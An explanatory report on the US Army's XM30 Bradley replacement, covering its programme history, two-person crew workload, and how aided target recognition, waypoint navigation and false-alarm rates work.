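# AI targeting and navigation for the US Army's Bradley replacement, the XM30

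## What did the Army ask for, and for which vehicle?

The XM30 is a tracked armoured vehicle that the US Army is developing to replace the M2 Bradley, which has been in service since 1981. Like the Bradley, it will carry infantry into battle and support them with a gun and missiles. Two soldiers will operate it, one fewer than a Bradley needs, and the Army wants artificial intelligence (AI) to help them find targets and drive.

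At the annual conference of the Association of the US Army in Washington on 12 October 2022, Brig. Gen. Geoffrey Norman called AI-enabled targeting and navigation "absolutely essential" for the Bradley's replacement. Norman directed the Next Generation Combat Vehicles Cross-Functional Team, an Army group that worked on what new armoured vehicles should be able to do. Demarest (2022) reported his remarks the next day in *Army seeking AI for targeting, navigation aboard Bradley replacement*.

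Norman said that what the Army wanted at first was "well within the realm of the feasible" and that the Army had already demonstrated it in the field under rigorous conditions. Soldiers' feedback and hands-on experiments had shaped the near-term list. Much of the work on sensors and algorithms was already under way elsewhere in the Army, so the Army was largely asking for existing technology to be put into a new vehicle. Later versions should be able to add technology that was still maturing.

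Norman's claim is confident, but in the remarks that Demarest quotes, he named no trial, rate of correct identifications or distance driven by software that could be used to check it. Bids to design and build prototypes were due the following month, so telling bidders that solutions were "available now" was partly a way of asking them to offer some. His remarks are good evidence of what the Army wanted but much weaker evidence that the technology worked.

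The request is also four years old. When Norman spoke on 12 October 2022, the vehicle existed only as competing digital designs, under the name Optionally Manned Fighting Vehicle (OMFV). The Army renamed it the XM30 Mechanized Infantry Combat Vehicle on 26 June 2023 (U.S. Army, *Army announces contract awards for OMFV*, 2023). By July 2026, General Dynamics Land Systems and American Rheinmetall Vehicles had competing prototypes. In a market analysis dated 27 July, *XM30* (2026), Forecast International expected soldiers to receive some that fall. On 12 October 2026, Tegler reported in *Test Plans Change, Small Distinctions Emerge Between XM30 Bradley Replacement Prototypes* (2026) that Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland and Fort Hood in Texas had prototypes.

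### The Bradley and its limits

An infantry fighting vehicle carries soldiers to the fight behind armour, then stays to support them after they climb out, firing at enemy infantry and armoured vehicles. An armoured personnel carrier mainly transports soldiers. The Army ordered the Bradley late in the Cold War to fight Soviet forces on the European plains. It has a 25 mm gun and an anti-tank missile launcher, and carries a commander, a gunner, a driver and seven infantry soldiers.

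An Army infantry squad has nine soldiers, but a Bradley has room for only seven of them, so no squad can ride together. Three squads have to split up across four Bradleys. *The Army's Optionally Manned Fighting Vehicle (OMFV) Program* (2021), a Congressional Research Service report for the US Congress, describes this as a problem for command as well as for seating.

The Army's main complaint is that decades of upgrades have left the Bradley without the spare weight capacity, space and electrical power for new equipment. According to some accounts collected by the Congressional Research Service, crews in Iraq after 2003 routinely switched off some of their electronics to power the devices that jammed roadside bombs. Engineers also had trouble fitting active protection systems, which detect an incoming rocket or missile and destroy it before it hits. When the Army chose its two XM30 contractors,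 Douglas Bush, then its head of acquisition, spoke of "the physical and economic limits of the Bradley" (Reinsch, 2023, *New Mechanized Infantry Combat Vehicle prototype contract awarded to two vendors*).

The power shortage affects AI because software that recognises targets needs good cameras and a fast computer, which in turn needs electricity and cooling. In 2018 the Army's preliminary requirements for the replacement included spare space, weight capacity, power and cooling. They listed artificial intelligence, along with reactive armour and directed-energy weapons, among the things the vehicle had to be able to accommodate. Four years later, Norman called AI essential.

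Despite these limits, Ukrainian crews have used the Bradley to destroy Russian infantry fighting vehicles and even a T-90M, one of Russia's best tanks, according to Forecast International, whose analyst thinks the main concern is the Bradley's age and dated technology. The design is widely judged to be "out of room" for additions, but the Army is still upgrading it and evidently finds some room when it has to. A new version, the M2A4E1, will serve in the same armoured brigades as the XM30.

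### The replacements that the Army cancelled

The Army has tried to replace the Bradley before, and the failures help to explain why Norman talked so much about feasibility.

Future Combat Systems began in 1999 as a family of networked vehicles and aircraft, both crewed and uncrewed. Its planners expected advanced sensors to give soldiers complete knowledge of the battlefield. They thought vehicles could then have thinner armour, because crews would see the enemy first and destroy him from beyond the line of sight. Several critical technologies did not perform as hoped. Army leaders kept changing the requirements, the industry-led management scheme proved unwieldy, and costs rose by a quarter. Defense Secretary Robert Gates effectively ended the programme in 2009, after the Army had spent $21.4 billion without reaching production.

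The Ground Combat Vehicle followed at once and had a narrower aim. In the U.S. Army's *Army announces Ground Combat Vehicle contracts*, Gen. Martin Dempsey, then the Army's chief of staff, described it as the first combat vehicle designed from the start for a battlefield full of improvised bombs. It would carry a full nine-soldier squad across country under armour. A 2010 review found that the plan relied on too many immature technologies and set too many performance requirements to be affordable. The Pentagon cancelled it in 2014, at an estimated cost of $1.5 billion.

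Sources count the failures differently. The Congressional Research Service lists these two, while Task & Purpose's *Inside the XM30 program* starts earlier, with the Armored Systems Modernization programme of the 1980s. The Army's first attempt at the OMFV could also be included. In March 2019 the Army asked companies for prototypes that met about 100 mandatory requirements within 15 months, and two vehicles had to fit inside one C-17 transport. BAE Systems, the Bradley's maker, declined to compete. The Army disqualified another team for missing the delivery deadline, which left a single bidder, and cancelled the competition in January 2020.

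The Army restarted the programme three weeks later with a short wish list in place of the mandatory requirements. In new guidance that April, it promised industry a way to add "relevant but immature technologies" over time. Norman's remarks in 2022 fit the same plan, which was to put only working technology on the first vehicles and leave space for the rest. This is a sensible reaction to two programmes that relied on technology before it was ready. But the plan depends heavily on the judgement, made by the people who wanted the vehicle, that target recognition and self-driving were ready by 2022.

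### The XM30 itself

The basic design has changed little since the Army described it in 2023. Two soldiers operate the vehicle and six more ride in it. The main gun is a 50 mm cannon, twice the calibre of the Bradley's, in an uncrewed turret. The vehicle will also have anti-tank missiles, a machine gun and a hybrid-electric drive, which combines an engine with electric motors. Both competing designs follow this outline. General Dynamics calls its version the Wolf, and American Rheinmetall bases its own on the Lynx, which its German parent company already sells abroad.

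The XM30 would carry six passengers, one fewer than the Bradley, so squads would still be divided between vehicles. Three nine-soldier squads need 27 seats. Four Bradleys have 28, but four XM30s would have only 24. The Army designed the earlier Ground Combat Vehicle around a full nine-soldier squad, but has since given up that goal.

Two other features matter more for the AI, and the first is the uncrewed turret. Because no one sits beside the gun, the crew has to aim through cameras and screens, and every command to the gun travels as an electronic signal. Recognition software can work on the same images the gunner sees.

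The Army also wants a hybrid drive because, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army's XM-30 Mechanized Infantry Combat Vehicle* (2026), it saves fuel, lets the vehicle move or keep watch quietly, and can supply power for electronic warfare equipment, defences against drones, active protection and command systems. Any computer that runs recognition software will draw on the same supply. Only tests of the complete vehicle can show whether that supply is large enough for all of these systems.

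### What the Army promised for the first vehicles

In 2023 the Army became more specific. Dan Heaton, who worked with Norman's team, told Popular Science by email that the XM30 would have three functions at "initial fielding", meaning on the first vehicles that ordinary units receive (*The Army's next armored troop transport will have AI target recognition*). At the time, the Army expected to equip the first of those units in fiscal year 2029.

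Waypoint navigation is the simplest of the three. A person marks a series of points on a map, and software drives the vehicle from one to the next.

Heaton called another "Artificial Intelligent Target Recognition", or AiTR. The abbreviation more often stands for aided target recognition, which is the clearer name. The software searches images from the vehicle's sensors and marks and labels possible targets, and a person then judges whether each label is right.

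The last item, "advanced fire control", is vaguer. Fire control is the equipment that works out where the gun must point for a shell to hit, given the distance and the movement of the target and the vehicle. Armies have used computers for this for decades, and Heaton's wording doesn't show how much of the XM30's version involves AI. The new gun makes the task harder. Forecast International describes a 50 mm round that can burst in the air, explode on contact, or explode a moment after contact. An air burst is useful only at the right distance, so the system needs an accurate range before the gunner fires.

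Heaton's 2023 list is narrower than Norman's request. It covers help with noticing, labelling and aiming at targets, but not with choosing which of several enemies to shoot first, which "targeting" could also include. "Navigation" could include choosing the route, but waypoint navigation leaves that choice, or at least its outline, to a person. Heaton said that all three functions were "designed to ease the cognitive burden of the two-person crew".

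The promise also included no numbers. Heaton did not say how often the recognition software had to be right, how many false alarms were acceptable, or over what kind of ground the vehicle had to drive itself. Reinsch, writing for the Army's own news service that June, listed the crew size, gun, turret and hybrid drive among the features that the companies had to provide, but mentioned sensors and fire control only in general terms and did not mention AI. The Army may well have set firm standards for the AI in unpublished contract documents. The public statements alone do not give enough detail to judge whether a finished XM30 meets what was promised.

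### Remote, assisted and autonomous operation

"Optionally manned", in the vehicle's old name, officially means that people can operate the vehicle by remote control while no crew is inside, according to the Congressional Research Service. The commander decides when to use it that way, according to the Pentagon's budget documents. The name has caused some confusion because it suggests an autonomous vehicle.

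Army officials said in a June 2023 briefing, before they announced the prototype contracts, that they did not intend the vehicle to be fully autonomous, according to AFCEA's *Army Awards Contracts for Partially Autonomous Tactical Vehicle*. It would have "drive by wire" and "shoot by wire" controls and could do a few things on its own, such as moving between waypoints. The officials' account is a better guide than that of a Forecast International analyst, who wrote more loosely that the programme was meant to produce "semi-autonomous and autonomous capabilities".

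To see the difference, suppose an XM30 has to cross a field and its thermal camera picks up a warm shape in the trees on the far side.

Under remote operation, the vehicle is empty, and its operators drive it from elsewhere using video sent over a radio link. They decide for themselves what they are seeing. None of this requires AI. The operators make the same decisions as a crew on board would, from a safer place but with a worse view, and they depend on the link staying up.

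In assisted operation, the crew is aboard. The driver may set waypoints and let the software steer while watching the ground ahead and keeping a hand near the controls. The recognition software draws a box around a warm shape and labels it as a vehicle. The gunner looks and agrees or disagrees with the label, and the crew decides whether to shoot. Most of what Heaton described is assisted operation.

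In autonomous operation, the software would choose its own route across a field, conclude that a shape was an enemy vehicle and act on that conclusion, without a person making the decision at that moment. The XM30 drives autonomously to a limited extent, because the software steers by itself between two waypoints, but officials did not promise autonomous shooting.

The categories can overlap in one vehicle. An XM30 with no crew aboard could drive itself along waypoints while a soldier supervises remotely and keeps full control of the gun. It therefore makes more sense to ask how autonomous each function is than whether the whole vehicle is autonomous.

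In a drive-by-wire vehicle, electronic signals control the steering, throttle and brakes in place of the mechanical linkages used in older vehicles. Shoot by wire applies the same idea to the gun. Both terms describe how a command reaches the machinery, whether it comes from a soldier in the hull, a soldier a kilometre away, or a program. Remote operation and assisted driving both need this wiring, so the Army can order it without having settled how much the software will eventually do.

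The officials at the 2023 briefing deliberately left open how autonomous the XM30 would become. They said that separate teams would develop the software and the vehicle, and that the XM30 could become more autonomous later if the technology matured enough. Much of the limit on its autonomy therefore comes from its software and the Army's rules, which the Army can change without building a new vehicle.

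## Why would a crew of two need AI?

The XM30's two soldiers will have to do work that three soldiers share in a Bradley. The Army accepts this because a smaller crew fits in a smaller vehicle, which costs less, is harder to hit and puts fewer lives at risk, according to Breaking Defense's *Two Men & A Bot* (2020). *An Exploration of Integrated Ground Weapons Concepts for Armor/Anti-Armor Missions* (Steeb, Brendley and colleagues, 1991) estimated that a third crew member would make its smallest tank design 30 inches longer and 5.5 tons heavier.

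When the Army restarted the programme in 2020, it let companies choose the gun, the weight and the number of passengers. That July, Breaking Defense reported that a crew of two was one of the few firm requirements in the draft terms. Much of the case for AI follows from that requirement.

### How three people share the work

In a Bradley, the driver watches the ground ahead and the gunner concentrates on the target in the sight. The commander looks in every other direction for the next target or threat, tells the driver where to go, reports by radio and directs the infantry. The gunner and commander both search and help identify what they find, so one can catch the other's mistake.

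Whether one person can do two of these jobs depends on which two. The theory behind the Army's workload models, described in *A Procedure for Collecting Mental Workload Data During an Experiment* (Mitchell, Abounader et al., 2009), is that each person has a limited capacity to see, hear, think and move, and that tasks interfere when they draw on the same capacity. A driver can fairly easily watch the track while listening to the radio, but can't watch it while searching a treeline. On the conflict scale in *Using IMPRINT to Translate Human Performance into System and Mission Effectiveness* (Mitchell and Samms, 2009), searching while listening scores 0.2 to 0.4, and doing two visual searches at once scores 0.7 to 0.9.

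Searching, identifying, aiming and driving all need the eyes, so one person does badly at two of them at once. Reporting and directing the infantry both need speech, and giving two spoken messages at once scores 1.0, the highest on the conflict scale, so even a Bradley's commander has to do one and then the other. Talking can also interfere with shooting. Steeb and colleagues thought three people would be better than two at engaging a target while passing on tactical information, and at firing the main gun and a second weapon on the move.

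Many French tanks in 1940 had a driver and one man in the turret, who had to find the enemy, aim and load. According to Breaking Defense, most German tanks divided that work among three men and consistently outfought the French ones, although France had more tanks and some of them had better guns and armour. Crew size was not the only reason France lost, but later designers took the lesson seriously.

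### One engagement, with three crew and with two

Suppose a Bradley is crossing open ground towards a wood when a missile passes just in front of it. The commander sees smoke at the left edge of the wood and calls out the direction. The driver speeds up and heads for a dip, while the gunner swings the turret towards the smoke and finds an armoured vehicle in the sight. The commander looks too, agrees that it is hostile and gives the order to fire.

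The gunner measures the range, fires, watches where the shells land and corrects the aim. By then the commander has stopped looking at the target. He is reporting the attack by radio, checking the rest of the wood for a second vehicle and deciding whether the infantry should get out in the dip.

Without the gunner, the crew is a driver and a commander who also works the gun. The first few seconds go much as before. But once the commander turns to the gun sight, nobody is watching the rest of the wood. The commander has to delay the report or give it while aiming. The driver picks the dip without advice, and nobody is planning where the infantry should go. The crew may not notice a second enemy vehicle until it fires.

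Breaking Defense reported that one of the infantry passengers will have access to the vehicle's sensors and can help the crew. That help ends when the infantry climb out, often in the middle of the fight.

Bauer and Walkush (1976), in *Crew Station and Skill Level Assessments for the MICV/ARSV Turret*, worked through similar situations second by second for the Bradley's forerunner. They compared one person in the turret with two, leaving the driver's job alone, so the comparison is close to a crew of two against a crew of three. These are their estimates for a platoon leader's vehicle:

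| Situation and weapon | Contact to first strike: one in turret | Contact to first strike: two in turret | Observation before strike: one in turret | Observation before strike: two in turret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack at night, cannon | 27 s | 23 s | 12 s | 29 s |
| Defence by day, missile | 48 s | 41 s | 13 s | 53 s |
| Withdrawal by day, missile | 54 s | 38 s | 24 s | 45 s |

Adding a gunner to the turret saves between 4 and 16 seconds, but it makes a larger difference to how much the crew can watch. A commander alone in the turret spends 40 to 50 percent of an engagement working the weapons. With a gunner, the commander can spend nearly all of the engagement observing and communicating.

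The observation figures make the larger crew look somewhat better than it is, because they add together the time of two people who may be looking at the same thing. The exercise was also done on paper, with times that researchers and Army staff estimated. It is still useful because it shows how crews spend their time, which the more recent public accounts of two-person crews leave out.

### Seeing through screens

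The XM30's uncrewed turret changes how the crew sees. A Bradley commander can open the hatch for a wide, natural view, but risks being shot. With the hatches closed, the crew depends on periscopes and sights. *Bradley Driving… In Stereo*, published by DVIDS, the US military's media service, describes the driver looking through mirrored sights with a limited field of view.

Cameras around the hull should therefore give the crew a better view than a closed Bradley does, though in some ways a worse one than an open Bradley. They can cover every direction and detect heat at night, but the crew loses the direct view and has to rely on the displays working. Mobility Engineering's *A Perspective on GVSC Crewstation Development* discusses the difficulty of fitting sensor images from all around a vehicle onto flat displays in a smaller crew space. Two people also can't watch all the images at once,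 so software could search the ones nobody is looking at.

Soldiers seem to value a direct view. When they tried out a new turret for a different Army vehicle, the Armored Multi-Purpose Vehicle, they asked for more transparent armour and the designers added it (Kowal, 2025, *Armament engineers leverage virtual reality to enhance gunner protection and lethality*).

### What studies of two-person crews found

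No published study shows that two people with software fight as well as three without it. The Army planned an experiment that could have tested this. *Use of Crew Augmentation Techniques to Reduce Combat Crew Size* (Anderson, Bryant and colleagues, 2018) describes a 30-day trial at Fort Stewart, Georgia, using a modified Bradley. The trial would compare a traditional crew of three, a modified crew of three and a crew of two in driving, gunnery and tactical exercises up to platoon level. The results do not seem to be public.

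Earlier work gave reasons for the trial. In a simulator that copied the ordinary Bradley, a crew of two could not work effectively because the driver sits apart from the turret. In computer models for Future Combat Systems, a crew member doing two separate jobs quickly became overloaded without technical help.

Mitchell and Samms modelled a future tank with a crew of three and with three ways of dividing the work between two. The best two-person version had a dedicated driver and one person as both commander and gunner. If the gunner also drove, the tank could not shoot on the move. Mitchell and Samms rated a crew of two "HIGH RISK", and the Army changed its requirements to include a third person. *Validation of improved research integration tool (IMPRINT) driving model for workload analysis* (Wojciechowski, 2004) found that the driver had the highest workload in every arrangement tested,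 and also recommended a dedicated driver.

These are predictions from models, and the Army's equipment has improved since. They are an argument against a crew of two without much help, and so also an argument for automation. If driving is the most demanding job, software that drives could free more attention than software that finds targets.

By July 2020 the Army had become more confident. Brig. Gen. Ross Coffman, who led its armoured vehicle modernisation before Norman, told Breaking Defense that two soldiers and a "virtual crewmember" could share the gunning, driving and commanding. His evidence included a trial then under way at Fort Carson, Colorado, where two-soldier crews drove modified Bradleys that also carried the soldiers controlling armed robotic vehicles. Coffman said these crews could manoeuvre, watch for threats and engage targets without being overwhelmed.

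The research on that trial is less encouraging. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) studied four soldiers in two modified-Bradley crews and eight who operated the robots. The soldiers did many tasks by hand and were slow to adopt the new technology, even after substantial training. On a scale from 0 to 100, trust in the cameras and related systems averaged 52 among the Bradleys' drivers and 43 among their gunners. Those averages come from only four soldiers and could easily have been different, but soldiers were also cautious in interviews, and faulty displays had made matters worse.

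The trial's gunnery scores were for the robots' crews, who fired by remote control. Two of the four scored crews reached the qualifying standard in all seven engagements. The two-person Bradley crews had little to do during the shooting, so the scores can't show whether two people can fight their own vehicle.

According to *1-7 Cav support Army senior leaders with robotic vehicles' decision-making* (Aliotta, 2022), the Army concluded at Fort Carson that a crew of two can shoot, move and communicate, but needs technology to reduce its mental load in long operations. This claim is more modest than Coffman's and probably fairer. It does not address how long two people can keep going or how they compare with three.

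Israel reached a similar conclusion in August 2019 but published less detail. Its Carmel programme asked three companies, IAI, Elbit and Rafael, to show that two soldiers could operate an armoured vehicle with the hatches closed. According to Defense Update, the companies built their demonstrators on old M113 carriers as stand-ins for a vehicle that did not yet exist. JNS's *Israel seeks to change the face of the battlefield* reports that after about a month of tests, the defence ministry's research head, Brig. Gen. Yaniv Rotem, said all three had succeeded. The ministry still planned to spend two months studying the results. Rotem gave no scores, number of crews or comparison with a crew of three.

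Israel acted on the trials by choosing IAI for the next phase, and the company began looking for an American partner to compete for a similar US Army programme, as Janes' *Israel selects IAI to develop Carmel AFV concept* (2021) reported. The selection shows that the ministry found the concept worth pursuing, but it doesn't show that two soldiers can do the work of three.

The US Army may have better evidence that it hasn't released. GAO's *Optionally Manned Fighting Vehicle* (2023), a review by Congress's auditors, examined an Army report that compared the planned vehicle's combat effectiveness with the Bradley's. The auditors could not judge whether the analysis was valid or reliable, because the report lacked the methods and data they needed. Army officials said classification had limited the report's detail on combat effectiveness.

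### The XM30 mock-up sessions

In January 2024 a dozen soldiers from Fort Riley, Kansas, many with long experience in the Bradley, tried mock-ups of possible XM30 designs at Detroit Arsenal in Michigan. *Soldier touchpoint guides XM30 design* (Heaton, 2024) describes two weeks of practical drills and discussion. The soldiers timed a team getting out of different layouts, and discussed the rear ramp, engine access and where to put the panels that show the infantry what is outside. They also talked about comfort, since infantry who have sat for hours in a cramped compartment may be slow to fight when they leave it.

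The sessions took place before either company began building its first prototype, when changes were still fairly cheap. Heaton's article, published on 7 February, mentions no changes that followed. It also doesn't describe a test of two people handling a simulated battle, so the sessions are better evidence about the passenger compartment than about the crew's workload.

### Could software do the third soldier's work?

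The three functions promised for the first XM30s could help with some of the competing tasks in the example above. Waypoint navigation could let the driver look up from the track. Target recognition could scan the wood while the commander aims, and better fire control could shorten the time spent aiming.

One of the competing teams, American Rheinmetall Vehicles, hopes to automate reporting. Its Lynx uses Lattice, software from the defence company Anduril. The company says Lattice will combine sensor information in a "Common Tactical Picture", automate reports and share information about targets, so that the crew can concentrate on its most important tasks. The company gives no test results. If the software works as described, the commander in the example could keep aiming while the first report goes out, but somebody would still have to decide what the infantry should do.

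Each of these aids also gives the crew something new to supervise. The driver has to notice when the software is steering towards a ditch, and the gunner has to check what the recognition software has marked. If it marks ten objects a minute and each takes three seconds to check, that uses half of the gunner's looking time, even if none of them is a target. Recognition software reduces the workload only if checking its suggestions takes less attention than searching without it. Its accuracy therefore affects the crew's workload as well as its shooting. There is also a danger that tired soldiers will accept its suggestions without checking them.

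Mitchell and Samms give an extreme example of how supervising a robot can interfere with a gunner's other work. In their model, a gunner watched for threats around the tank while monitoring a robotic vehicle. Because both tasks were visual searches, they applied a 90 percent accuracy penalty to one of them, so the gunner might miss nine out of ten nearby threats. The penalty is an assumption and seems very harsh, but they cite a laboratory experiment in which watching the tank's surroundings was the task that suffered.

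The Army has underestimated how many people it needs to supervise machines in the field. During tests of robotic combat vehicles in summer 2024, one unit decided it needed three control vehicles for every two robots, not the two the Army had expected, according to Breaking Defense's *More soldiers, control vehicles may be required* (2024). Controlling a separate robot is harder than supervising software in one's own vehicle, so the XM30 may need fewer extra people than the robots did.

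Companies were divided about the crew of two from the start. One industry source told Breaking Defense in 2020 that two people would be "overwhelmed with decision making, no matter how much AI is added". Another called the requirement high-risk but achievable with enough time and money. General Dynamics had designed its 2019 prototype for three people, with the option of going down to two as automation improved.

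A third crew member is also useful outside combat. Task & Purpose's *Why Tanks Need 4 Crew Members, Not 3*, an opinion piece by an officer with long experience of tanks, lists guard duty, maintenance, meals, sleep and guiding the vehicle on foot through tight places. If one crew member must always be on watch, two people have 12 hours a day each for everything else, while three have 16. The XM30's infantry could take some turns on watch while they are with the vehicle.

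## How does AI find and identify a target from a vehicle?

A crew of two has less time to search, so the Army wants software to share that job. In *The Bradley Fighting Vehicle Is Getting a Deadly Upgrade* (The National Interest, first published in March 2021), Gen. John Murray, a former Bradley gunner and commander who later led Army Futures Command, described how crews search without it. The gunner and commander each sweep part of an arc of about 180 degrees, then cross into the other's part. Murray also remembered using flashcards to test young soldiers on vehicle types. He thought an algorithm could scan much faster.

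Ordinary units were still waiting for the technology almost three years after Norman told XM30 bidders that solutions were "available now". *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* (Lafontaine, 2025) quotes a programme lead at an Army sensor laboratory who said in August 2025 that aided target recognition "has not yet been fielded".

### From the camera to the crew

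Suppose an XM30 stops two kilometres from an enemy armoured vehicle that is just inside a wood. The Army has published little about the design of the XM30's recognition software, but most such systems go through similar steps.

The process starts with a camera. A thermal camera records infrared radiation, which warmer objects give off more strongly, so a running engine or a recently fired gun looks bright against cool leaves, even in complete darkness. A daylight camera shows colour and finer detail but needs light. According to Leonardo DRS's *Improved Bradley Acquisition Subsystem (IBAS)*, the Bradley's current sight has both, along with a laser rangefinder and a device that can track two targets. The trade magazine European Security & Defence reports that the XM30 will have a newer, third-generation thermal camera. L3Harris, which makes the sights for the Lynx version, says they can identify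 threats from further away, but doesn't say how much further.

Unlike its shape, a vehicle's heat changes. When the vehicle is nearly the same temperature as the ground, the contrast between them fades. The camera's electronics also compress a wide range of heat measurements into the 256 shades of an ordinary digital image and adjust the contrast to suit the scene, so the same tank can look different next to a burning truck or through another manufacturer's camera.

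The software then searches the image for anything that might be a target. *Enhancing Combat Effectiveness* (Craven, 2025), written by an instructor at the Bradley gunnery school, advises human crews to scan quickly for anything irregular and then look more closely. It lists small, camouflaged and isolated targets as hard to find, along with anything at the edge of the view, and notes that fatigue makes the job harder. Software doesn't get tired and can search the edge of an image as thoroughly as the middle, but small, faint and partly hidden objects are difficult for it too, because the image contains little information about them.

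If the software finds a warm shape between two tree trunks, it draws a box around the shape and calculates a score for each type of object on its list, perhaps 0.84 for a tank and 0.11 for a personnel carrier. It repeats this for every new image, at least several times a second.

A tracking program links the boxes from one image to the next, so the crew sees one moving object instead of a stream of separate alerts. Tracking can also remove some mistakes by checking whether a detection persists. For example, if a detector finds a real vehicle in 90 percent of images and wrongly marks a particular rock in 2 percent, the chance of three detections in a row is 73 percent for the vehicle and less than one in 100,000 for the rock, assuming each image is independent. Real images are not independent, so tracking removes brief false detections much better than persistent ones. A sun-warmed rock that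 looks like a hull in one image will probably look like a hull in the next.

The software can then rank the remaining objects and show the crew the most urgent ones. The ranking might depend on type, distance, score or which way a gun is pointing, but the Army's public descriptions of the XM30 don't include the criteria. The order matters because two busy crew members will look first at whatever is at the top. Hiding well makes a missile team dangerous, and it could also give the team a low score.

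Finally, a crew member judges the marked object. In the drone-borne system that Lafontaine describes, detections appear on a soldier's handheld display, and a squad leader who tried it liked being able to choose which to put forward for attack. Murray described a faster process for vehicles, in which the algorithm determines whether an object is a target, turns the weapon towards it, and selects the aim and the ammunition. This would save seconds, but the crew would be judging the target with the gun already pointing at it. That may make it harder for them to reject the algorithm's choice, even if the rules leave the decision to fire with a person.

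### What "identify" means

Soldiers and engineers use several terms for how much an observer knows about a target. *Acquisition Level Definitions and Observables for Human Targets, Urban Operations* (Self, Miller and Dixon, 2005) gives the definitions that the Army's night-vision laboratory adopted for its models of how people search. Detection means noticing something that might be of military interest and acting to look closer. Classification means telling a tracked vehicle from a wheeled one. Recognition means telling a tank from a personnel carrier, and identification means telling one model of tank from another, such as an American M1A2 from a Russian T-80.

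Each level needs a better image than the one before. In experiments in 1957 and 1958, John Johnson, a scientist at the same laboratory, asked volunteers to look at scale models through night-vision equipment. In modern terms, they had an even chance of detecting a target when it was about 2 pixels across, recognizing it at about 8 pixels, and identifying it at about 13.

Doubling an object's distance halves its width in pixels. By Johnson's figures, a vehicle that an observer could just detect at 6 kilometres would have to come within 1.5 kilometres to be recognised and within about 950 metres to be identified. Software and newer cameras will have different limits from Johnson's volunteers, but a system will still tend to detect objects well before it can reliably identify them. A crew that knows this will treat a label on a distant object as a guess.

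The crew can reach any of these levels without knowing whose vehicle it is. Self and colleagues write that even at the most detailed level, the observer has not confirmed "the force allegiance of the weapon system or human". The Army's older definition of identification, from about 1992, included allegiance. The word has therefore had two meanings within one laboratory, which makes some official statements hard to interpret. Coffman, Norman's predecessor, told The National Interest that "our enemies may shoot on 'detect.' We shoot on 'identify.'" This is reassuring if "identify" includes allegiance, but it is not much of a safeguard if the word means only the model of the vehicle.

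Allegiance is the hardest thing to establish because the image often doesn't show it. Russia and Ukraine both use the T-72 tank and the BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle, and each has captured vehicles from the other. Even if a recognition system correctly labeled a T-72, a Ukrainian crew would need other information to decide whether to shoot, such as where friendly units are, which way the vehicle came from, and what it is doing. Markings may help, but they are small, mud can cover them, and a thermal camera may not show paint. A radio system that reports the positions of friendly vehicles can help prevent mistakes, but a vehicle that sends no report may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend with a broken radio.

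People are harder still to identify. Self and colleagues write that an observer may have to tell apart a rifle, a rake and a shovel, or a handgun, a grenade and a mobile phone. They say that deciding whether someone is a combatant does not fit into the simple order of levels, because the observer has to weigh clothing, posture and carried objects together with knowledge of the situation. Craven is more optimistic and writes that thermal cameras allow crews to tell combatants from non-combatants. The cameras may help, since a warm hand on a long object is visible at night, but a farmer and a soldier give off the same heat, so Self and colleagues' account seems more realistic.

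### How a network learns to draw the box

Recognition software today usually uses a neural network, a long series of calculations with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. The network takes in the brightness of each pixel and outputs boxes around possible objects, each with a score for every type of object.

Before training, people mark the vehicles in a large set of images and record the type of each one. The network then processes an image, and a formula measures how far its boxes and labels are from the correct ones. The result is called the loss. The training program works out how the loss would change if each weight were slightly larger or smaller, and moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces it:

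new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss

The program does this for each image and goes through the whole set many times. Nobody gives the network a rule that tanks have turrets. It may learn to rely on turrets, or on mud if most of the tanks in the training images were standing in mud. Developers therefore test it on images they didn't use in training.

In *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*, Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues (2026) followed this method on a small scale at TNO, a Dutch research institute. They collected 959 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle from the web, and used 360 to train a detector, 150 to choose the best version and 449 to test it. Such a small set was enough because they started with a network that others had trained on a very large number of everyday images. It could already detect edges,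 wheels and shadows, and only had to learn how a Leopard tank differs from an Abrams.

A network of this kind can label only the types on its list, so it may miss an unfamiliar vehicle or label it as whatever type it most resembles. A score of 0.84 means an 84 percent chance of being right only if somebody has checked that about 84 of every 100 boxes with that score are correct, and only in conditions like those of the test.

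### Missed targets and false alarms

The software alerts the crew only when a detection's score reaches a set threshold. At a threshold of 0.9, the crew would see few alerts and most would be real, but they would miss the tank in the wood, which scored 0.84. At 0.3, they would see the tank along with many warm rocks. Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but misses more targets, and only a better detector or better images can reduce both errors.

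How much the crew can trust an alert also depends on how common real targets are. In an invented example, the software scans 1,000 objects, of which 10 are enemy vehicles and the rest are things like bushes, rocks and farm machinery. It detects 90 percent of the enemy vehicles and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other 990 objects. The crew gets 9 true alerts and about 20 false ones, so only about 31 percent of the alerts are right.

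If *p* is the share of objects that are enemy vehicles, *d* the share of those that the software detects, and *f* the share of other objects that it wrongly flags, then:

share of alerts that are right = (*p* × *d*) / (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

The first three rows of this table keep the same software and change only the number of enemy vehicles. The last two return to 10 vehicles and change the threshold. All the figures are illustrative.

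| Case | Enemy vehicles in 1,000 objects | Enemy vehicles detected | Other objects flagged | True alerts | False alerts | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10 | 90% | 2% | 9 | 20 | 31% |
| Rarer target | 1 | 90% | 2% | 0.9 | 20 | 4% |
| Commoner target | 100 | 90% | 2% | 90 | 18 | 83% |
| Lower threshold | 10 | 97% | 5% | 9.7 | 50 | 16% |
| Higher threshold | 10 | 70% | 0.5% | 7 | 5 | 59% |

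If only one in 1,000 objects is an enemy vehicle, about 24 of every 25 alerts from the same software are wrong. A trial on a range full of target vehicles can therefore make alerts look far more reliable than they would be on a quiet stretch of the front.

The example also shows why a single accuracy figure can mislead. Murray told The National Interest that, with good training data, 98 percent accuracy was "not unimaginable". He was expressing a hope and did not say what the 98 percent would measure. If accuracy means the share of correct decisions, the software in the original example scores about 98 percent, because it is right about 979 of the 1,000 objects. Yet most of its alerts are wrong, and software that never raised an alert would score 99 percent by the same measure.

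The software can still help the crew decide where to look, even though two out of three alerts are wrong. If each alert takes three seconds to check, the crew can deal with all 29 in about a minute and a half, whereas looking at all 1,000 objects for three seconds each would take 50 minutes. But the alerts are far too unreliable for deciding where to shoot. A crew that searches only where the software points will also miss the tenth vehicle, which produced no alert.

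### Why training images are scarce

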